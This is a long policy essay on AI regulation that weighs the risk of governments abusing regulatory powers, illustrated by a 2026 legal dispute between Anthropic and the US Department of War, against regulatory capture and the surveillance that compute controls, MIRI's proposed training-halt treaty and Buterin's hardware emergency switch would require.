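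The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, argued in March 2026 that a regulator built around terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" would hand a power-hungry leader a "fully loaded bazooka", because a government could interpret those terms however it liked. In his examples, officials could block a model as manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs were a mistake, or treat a model that refused to help with mass surveillance as a threat to national security. They could also ban any model with its own sense of right and wrong as an autonomy risk, because it could refuse an unconstitutional order.

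Patel cites the Patriot Act of 2001 as a precedent. The act let the US government collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting nearly every phone record in the country, because some might prove useful. A secret court approved the programme for years.

Patel expects AI to make such powers more tempting, because no agency has ever had enough staff to look at everything it could collect. He estimates that a model could examine one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras for about $30 billion a year. If prices kept falling tenfold each year, the cost would be $300 million two years later. The government would also need models that didn't refuse to do this.

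Patel accepts the argument that competition can stop a company from adopting costly safeguards on its own. But he thinks Anthropic and other supporters of regulation have been naive about who would hold the power. He would rather ban particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws that limit what the government may do with AI.

He also concedes that governments will regulate AI in some way regardless of his views, and that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt them to seize control. He therefore identifies a danger but doesn't show that every design would fail.

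Clear definitions can rule out the crudest abuses raised in the objection. The FRONTIER Act would limit catastrophic risk to mass casualties and very large property damage, which could not honestly be read to include an opinion about tariffs. Without a definition, "autonomy risk" could cover almost any model that refuses a request. But the phone records case shows the danger of relying on wording alone, since officials stretched the ordinary word "relevant" with a court's approval.

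### The Department of War and Anthropic

Patel was writing about a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written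 to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February 2026 and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that, with these two threats, Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

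Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

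Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. This is the enlightened dictatorship objection applied to a company, and it had some basis. According to Emil Michael, a senior defence official, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

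Patel thinks the department had every right to refuse such terms, and says he would probably have refused them himself, because an army can't depend on a supplier that might cut it off. But he objects to the attempt to ruin the rest of the company's business because it wouldn't sell on the government's terms.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the restrictions on 26 March, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

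Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it he warned of back doors into Claude, but by August the government had largely abandoned this claim, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the department had installed it. He also complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation violated the statute.

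The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear a defence system would fail when it was needed, because restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped government users from completing some tasks. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats.

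| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
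| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The opposite results depended partly on a few words. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to cover what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. A restriction Anthropic openly built into Claude could therefore count as manipulation. This is close to Patel's prediction that officials would treat a model's refusals as a security threat, and it happened under a statute not written for AI.

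The California ruling gives more support to the view that careful drafting can restrain a government. The narrower statute gave Judge Lin grounds to strike down the designation, and nothing in it let Hegseth forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. But the statute did not stop him from trying. It required a written finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and he signed one even though the record discussed no alternatives.

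On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

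### Executive Order 14409 and the June letter

While these cases were under way, the administration was deciding whether to review frontier models before release. In early May there were reports that it might require government clearance for some of them. The National Law Review (2026) notes that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval. Trump was due to sign a draft order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. He signed a weaker one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

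The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, told several agencies to set up a voluntary review within 60 days. It would work as follows:

1. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
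3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The order adds that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless identifies "significant institutional architecture" in it. Congress could later make the review compulsory, and by then the agencies might already have the tests and staff to run it.

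On 5 June Trump also signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. Mondaq reports that it tells agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policies. That phrase could cover a company's public criticism as well as its failure to deliver. The same memorandum forbids national security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

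A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement anyway, in a letter to Anthropic signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreigners on its own staff. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg. Anthropic then cut off every customer, American or not, to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and this took Claude Fable 5 offline. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June in a letter described in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

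The government's reasons are less clear. It did not publish the June order when issuing it. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to get round its models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that the department most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets it send a company a private letter requiring a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad about an AI model.

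Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of the earlier quarrel. The administration later put similar pressure on OpenAI, which counts against this suspicion, though it may have had different reasons for pressuring each company.

The executive order's promise not to require licences did not prevent the letter, because the promise applied only to the voluntary review and another clause preserved every agency's existing powers.

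### Whether a regulator would add a power or limit the old ones

The United States had no AI regulator in 2026, but its government could still exclude a leading developer from federal work and make it take two models offline. These powers came from procurement and export laws. The government also threatened to use a wartime production law, but did not. Patel lists other powers a president could use, such as antitrust cases, permits for the power stations that data centres need, and contracts with Anthropic's chip suppliers. The government would have all these powers even without an AI regulator.

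Patel draws the opposite lesson, reasoning that if officials could do this with statutes that had nothing to do with AI, they would do worse with one aimed directly at it. He is right about any new law that only adds a power. An official who wants to punish a developer will choose whichever power is easiest to use, and giving him another can't make the punishment harder to carry out.

A licensing agency would also let officials punish a company less openly. Hegseth had to make a formal determination, which gave Anthropic something to challenge in court. A licensing official who disliked a company could delay its application and say that the tests were taking longer than expected. The company might suspect the real reason but would struggle to prove it.

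A new law limits officials only if it also stops them from using some of the powers they already have. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure for imminent catastrophic risks would do this, and might have governed the June letter. But it would not have applied to the supply chain designation, which arose from a contract. Even a well-drafted AI law would therefore have prevented at most one of the two episodes.

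The courts are a better check on long bans than on short ones. Judge Lin blocked the supply chain designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a federal court. The export licence requirement lasted 18 days, so if Anthropic had sued on the first day and got an order just as fast, the requirement would have ended only about one day sooner. A rule that made officials give their reasons at the start would probably have helped more than a hearing weeks later.

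In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. Just Security argued that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except to send private letters to one company at a time.

Neither addresses Patel's deepest worry, that a hostile administration would choose the people who ran the new process. His argument is strongest against an agency that must approve every model under undefined standards. It is much weaker against a law that defines a few severe dangers, requires published reasons and removes the informal alternatives, because a government willing to abuse that law could already do as much without it.

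### How licences protect established companies

Companies can also misuse a regulator without bribing anyone, because expensive licensing rules can protect large developers from smaller competitors. Suppose a licence costs $40 million in tests and legal work for each model and takes six months to obtain. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on the licence. A start-up with revenue of $80 million would spend half of its revenue, and would have to pay its engineers for six months before it could sell the new model.

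The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that an honest agency that approves products can end up favouring older and larger firms. One reason might be that its staff already know these firms' work and need less time to trust a new application. An advantage for big companies therefore doesn't prove that they control the regulator, though it would give them a reason to defend the rules.

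A licence requirement based on compute alone could block a start-up before it has earned anything, because training its first competitive model might take 10^26 operations. A revenue test like the one in the FRONTIER Act's top tier removes most of this problem, but it leaves out a small company with a dangerous model.

A threshold would do less to address Howard's fear that established developers would come to influence the licensing board. The few licensed companies would deal with the board regularly, and the exempt companies would have little reason to monitor it.

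### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had described his own fear of where the technology was heading.

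Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a public statement a week later. He said the company preferred a single federal standard and had supported California's SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He added that the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

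The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, because a company that wanted to keep them out would be unlikely to support a law that placed its heaviest duties on companies of its own size. It is a weaker answer to the concern about large rivals. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, so it would have less work to do under a law requiring one than a competitor starting from nothing would. The advantage under SB 53 is small, because other leading developers also had frameworks and each may write its own. It would be larger if a regulator made Anthropic's methods the standard for everyone.

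Whether Clark's fear was sincere matters less than Sacks's charge implies. People can believe a rule is necessary and also profit from it, so a legislature has to judge the rule by its effects. Later events don't settle the question of motive either. The federal government treated Anthropic as an enemy in 2026, which suggests that the company had not captured the government, but it may have tried and failed.

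Industry can also influence a government by keeping its rules weak, which political scientists sometimes call corrosive capture. Trump rejected the stronger draft order in May 2026, reportedly after Sacks, who had already left his post, raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). That doesn't show that Sacks was serving the industry, since he may have thought the draft was bad policy. By the same reasoning, supporting a rule isn't evidence of capture either.

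### What studies of other industries have found

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), claiming that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He argued that companies have more reason to organise than their customers do. Suppose a rule makes a hundred million customers pay five protected companies an extra $1 billion a year in total. Each company gains $200 million and will pay lobbyists to keep the rule, while each customer loses only $10, so few will even write a letter opposing it.

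Stigler's examples included US airlines. A federal board decided which companies could fly between states, and he noted that it had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Congress removed most of these controls in 1978, over the objections of many airlines, and later abolished the board. The case supports Howard's argument, because a licensing board protected the same companies for forty years. It also shows that a legislature can take such a power back, although passengers had paid higher fares in the meantime.

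More recent studies follow individual officials, and their findings don't all support Stigler's. Many US patent examiners later work for companies whose applications they handled, and Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that went on to hire them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) mostly found the reverse among lawyers who brought cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospect of a private job seemed to make these lawyers tougher, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill, though there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

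The difference may lie in what the next employer wants. A law firm wants a lawyer who can win, while a company applying for a patent mainly wants the patent, so an examiner who hopes to work there can please it by granting one. An AI official deciding on a licence would be closer to the examiner's position. AI developers can also pay far more than the government, and there are so few of them that a specialist who offended two or three might have nowhere else to go.

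Regulators can be lenient without being captured. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors were required to examine in turn. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. There was no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained their leniency. A national AI regulator might be too lenient for a similar reason if its government regarded a handful of developers as vital to economic growth or to competition with China, and banning officials from joining those companies would not prevent this.

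None of these studies can show how often capture happens, because researchers tend to examine agencies already suspected of it and need some idea of what an uncaptured agency would have done. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and the historian David Moss complain that scholars often diagnose capture on thin evidence. They treat capture as a matter of degree and argue that good design can reduce it. Stigler's "as a rule" therefore goes further than the evidence, but the airline and patent studies are enough reason to consider capture a serious risk for any agency that grants permissions.

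Public attention may give AI regulation some protection from company influence. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that managers usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore, but lose much of that advantage once an issue becomes prominent. Few industries received more attention than frontier AI in 2026. But voters who followed the break-in at Hugging Face may take no interest in how a regulator defines an adequate test, and companies are likely to have the most influence over details like that.

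## How much coercion enforcement would need

Howard warned that a licensing board would need surveillance of computers everywhere. Whether he is right depends on the board's goal. A government that wants five companies to test their models needs little more than auditors and courts. Stopping everyone on Earth from training a dangerous model would take inspectors in foreign data centres and some way of dealing with a state that refuses to admit them.

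### Company rules, a national ban and a worldwide halt

| | Company rules | National ban | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A few large developers follow safety procedures | Nobody in the country trains a dangerous model | Nobody anywhere trains one |
| Who officials watch | Those developers | Everyone who makes, sells, hosts or owns enough AI chips | The same groups in every country, AI researchers, and governments themselves |
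| What they inspect | Safety plans, test results, logs and test environments | Chip sales, data centres, electricity use and what the chips are running | All of this, with foreign inspectors present, and research as well |
| What force backs the rule | Fines, court orders and suspension of a model | Searches, seizure of chips and prison | Sanctions, export controls and, in the last resort, sabotage or military force |

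Rules for AI companies need the least force because officials already know who the developers are, and the developers have offices, bank accounts and customers to lose. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, notes that Claude Fable 5 went offline three days after its release because of a private letter from the Commerce Department in June 2026. Whether or not the letter was justified, officials didn't have to search a building or monitor the public to enforce it.

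Most of the bills before Congress set rules for companies, so the fear of mass surveillance is a weak objection to them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar point about California's SB 1047 in *d/acc* (2025). The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he thought even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below that, though opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI.

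A national ban is harder to enforce because some of the people it covers will hide. Officials would probably begin with the companies that sell chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and certify their physical security, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Fudan University describes a draft export rule, which the government later withdrew, that would have made licensing depend on how much computing power a buyer wanted. Such rules reveal who has bought a lot of chips, but officials would have to inspect data centres to learn what the buyers do with them.

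Even perfect enforcement at home would not stop a foreign developer from training and publishing the same model. The government would have to control who could download it or persuade other countries to adopt the ban too.

Supporters of company rules sometimes defend them by citing dangers that the rules could not contain for long. If a model could help one person kill millions, rules followed by five developers would protect the public only until a sixth that did not follow them could afford to train a similar model.

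### How the group under control grows

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper as researchers find better methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today. If hardware prices stay constant and the number of operations needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cost after *t* years is $100 million / *r*ᵗ.

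| Years from now | Cost if compute falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $13,000 |

At $100 million, officials might have to watch a few dozen organisations. At $410,000, they would also have to consider university departments, small start-ups and well-funded criminals. At $13,000, they would have to consider millions of households. Hardware prices would probably fall too. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of the same computing power falls 30% a year, which would lower the five-year costs to about $69,000 and $2,200.

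Estimates of these efficiency gains are very uncertain, and the sixfold column is included only to show how much depends on them. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. But a commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 plan for slowing AI development, estimated that about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a limit on compute would also slow the fall in costs. The table also leaves out salaries, and a gang with $410,000 might not find engineers willing to work for it.

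Howard imagined volunteers linking their gaming machines to train a banned model. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest training run spread over separate locations was only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model and used specialised AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Officials who wanted to stop people from training today's best models could therefore ignore home computers for now. After five years of threefold annual improvements, the same model would need only 0.02–0.04% of today's devices. That is still more than a million machines, but a ban meant to last for decades would eventually have to address them.

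### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what a government would have to do if ordinary people could easily cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

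In Bostrom's main example, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. No government could have collected all the glass and metal. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the survivors would have accepted informers, police raids on homes and constant monitoring.

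Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves his "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every serious crime in advance, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

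Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this destructive minority. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The threat of prison would not deter them, so the police would have to catch every one of them before they attacked, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. In his most extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings, and an officer investigates anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

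Preventive policing would not stop governments from attacking each other, and a single country that failed to police its citizens could endanger everyone else. Bostrom therefore argues that the world would also need global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He concludes that his argument gives a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning one that other reasons might outweigh. He says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance because he thinks people already know them, but they are large. In Patel's example of a government that watches every American surveillance camera, the people with access to the recordings are the danger.

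*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection holds up well for weapons that take a team to build, because the few people who want to use them also have to find each other. It is weaker if one person can act alone.

Bostrom recognises that narrower controls can work while a dangerous technology depends on something scarce. He suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. For AI, the scarce ingredient is advanced chips, and a ban could rely on controlling them while they remained hard to get, as plutonium is. If ordinary computers became powerful enough to replace them, enforcement would look more like the search for glass and batteries.

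### A treaty to halt training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. They have drafted a treaty to stop its development, possibly for decades, under an executive council that the United States and China would lead. Its main terms are:

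- A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither.
- A search for existing AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections at short notice. Officials would track new chips from the factory.
- A ban on keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
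- Continuous access to the monitored facilities for inspectors, until tamper-resistant devices on the chips can do more of the checking.
- A ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services to detect breaches.
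- Export controls, visa bans and economic sanctions against countries that stay outside or cheat, and other means of disrupting their work if these fail.

The treaty does not specify those other means but compares them to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. A government may go as far as using military force to stop a weapons programme, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

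The ban would begin at 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The chip limit fits the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 operations. If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the higher one.

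The research ban exists because training a model of a given ability takes less computation each year. If the amount needed kept falling threefold a year, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would produce what takes 10^24 today. Anyone with 16 unregistered chips could finish such a run in a week without breaking the training limit. Scher and colleagues say the alternative to the ban is to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers, which they consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They would rather restrict the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who can do the research.

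The restriction would reduce surveillance of the public but seriously burden those researchers. A government would have to decide which ideas they could work on, and it might suppress findings that would make AI safer. Supporters of a slowdown disagree about such restrictions. The AI Futures Project's plan would slow research in some ways but require companies to publish their algorithms, so that no company or country could get far ahead. In a discussion of the plan, a commenter proposed restricting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to stricter measures if there were political will for them and someone found a way to reduce the damage.

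Scher and colleagues also argue that waiting would require more coercion. If governments halt development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, they only have to control training. Once such a model exists, they also have to control everyone who might run a copy. This is their best reply to people who would wait for clearer evidence, but it assumes that governments can tell roughly where the danger begins. They admit that nobody can, and deliberately set the limit low.

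The halt has to be worldwide because a country that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not stop others, another competitor might catch up in a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not close to signing such a treaty. NIPP (2026), a US national security think tank, doubts that an agreement with China would be worth having. It argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing its obligations, and that rules on AI would therefore mainly hold back the United States. The treaty's inspections are meant to make trust unnecessary, but they can only reveal cheating. The other side would still have to respond, and it might hesitate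 to impose sanctions on a country with nuclear weapons and a very large economy. As a smaller first step, the think tank IFP proposes that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement.

### Whether AI chips are like uranium

Treaty advocates often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades without watching everyone who uses electricity. The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* rejects the comparison. Its author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, accepts that some of those controls are justified, as are checks on who buys the chips.

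Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so an inspector can make sure that it goes to a power station and ignore the people who use the power. AI chips, by contrast, are general-purpose, so the same data centre might train a language model, forecast the weather and help a company design a drug. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would identify the dangerous work and leave everyone else's private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Strict control would therefore intrude on the privacy and freedom of people who have done nothing dangerous.

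The essay's other objection is that whoever controlled the world's chips would have enormous power. If democracy were already weakening, a government might use this power to make its rule permanent. The result might be worse than extinction, because people could suffer greatly under it with no prospect of escape. The essay concludes that strict controls probably create more danger than they prevent.

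It gives no figures for either danger, but an invented example shows that the disagreement depends on both how likely and how bad people think each outcome is. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 4% but add a 3% risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would sign it, while someone who thought dictatorship more than twice as bad as extinction would refuse. If the added risk were 8%, both would refuse.

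Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing also risks dictatorship. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They concede that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, and they propose safeguards: narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is a real prospect, because if it is many decades away, the treaty would create risks without the benefit.

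The reply to the charge of intrusion is that few places would need inspection. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a small number of factories can make. Astral Codex Ten puts the price of one such chip, the H100, at $40,000, so nobody has one in an ordinary laptop. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the factories, their customers and the data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten compares this to American rules that require factories and pharmacies handling addictive medicines such as Xanax to register and keep records. It says most people hardly notice those rules.

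The comparison with medicines is less reassuring about customers, since pharmacies record each patient's purchase in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Astral Codex Ten also acknowledges that the plan has real drawbacks. It would ban the training of new openly released models after 2030. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but if production of phones and computers nearly doubled from its current level, which could happen in the mid-2030s, governments might have to tax these devices or require chips that can't train AI.

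The advocates are right that locating large data centres doesn't require mass surveillance. Finding out what the chips inside are doing raises more of a privacy concern, because they process many customers' private data. Scher and colleagues would begin by checking only whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. That would reveal much less than reading customers' files, but inspectors would need physical access because methods of checking this remotely are still at an early stage. The small number of data centres also doesn't answer the objection about permanent power, because it would make it easier for a government to take control of them all.

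### Buterin's proposal for a shared switch

Buterin tried to design an emergency stop that nobody could use against a particular rival. It would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if near-superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe. He would prefer to rely on liability, and would add the stop only if convinced that AI needed stronger rules.

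Manufacturers would build a trusted component into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer devices. The hardware would stop working unless it received digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military links. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one company's chips running while switching off its competitor's.

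This removes one of a licensing agency's worst temptations, to punish a critic by delaying its application. Buterin also thinks it would be hard to exempt the military, whereas most safety laws exempt it by default. He considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI disaster. But the switch would not replace a government's other powers, so officials could still restrict a single company's model by letter, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5.

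The design divides the power to keep the chips running among three bodies, but any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. Suppose each body has a 1% chance in any week of wrongly withholding its signature, whether by mistake or under pressure from a government. If all three must sign, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is about 79%. If any two signatures were enough, the chance would be about 1.5%, but two bodies would then have to withhold their signatures to stop a real danger.

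An all-or-nothing switch is also a poor response to a single reckless developer. Hospitals and banks that relied on AI would lose it too, so the three bodies might wait too long to use the switch. Chips made before the scheme began would not have the component, and a government could secretly make new ones without it. Somebody would have to look for both kinds of chip, so the scheme would still need much of the inspection in MIRI's treaty.

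Buterin calls the switch a stopgap because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. He would use the extra time to improve defences such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, which would still protect people after the switch stopped being useful.

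## Whether a powerful regulator can be held to account

Dividing a power among several bodies, as Buterin's switch does, makes it harder for one official to misuse that power, but it gives the people affected no say in how those bodies behave. A dictator's subjects may live under sensible laws and still have no way to object to them, so whether a regulator resembles a dictatorship depends largely on what people can do when they think it is wrong.

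### Pettit's test for domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the slave of a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never gives a cruel order and lets him do as he pleases. The slave depends on his master's goodwill and has to take care not to lose it, which Pettit calls domination. In Pettit's view, a law that interferes with people doesn't dominate them if they control the officials who make and enforce it.

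By this test, the number of releases a regulator blocks doesn't determine whether it dominates developers. Pettit thinks people need to know the reasons for a decision, have a way to challenge it, and get a hearing from somebody who can change it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he adds that those who lose should be able to regard the result as tough luck, rather than as a sign that somebody powerful is against them.

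Suppose two developers each wait six months for a licence. The first failed a test whose pass mark the regulator had published, then lost an appeal to an independent judge. The second has heard nothing since its chief executive criticised the president. The delay gives only the second developer a reason to keep its opinions to itself in future.

Wills concedes in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that supervisors can have real power with limited accountability. For example, if a supervisor remarks in a meeting that a release seems unwise, the company may delay it to stay on good terms, but it has no order to challenge in court. A law could require a written record of any advice that delays a release, though supervisors and companies might then speak less frankly.

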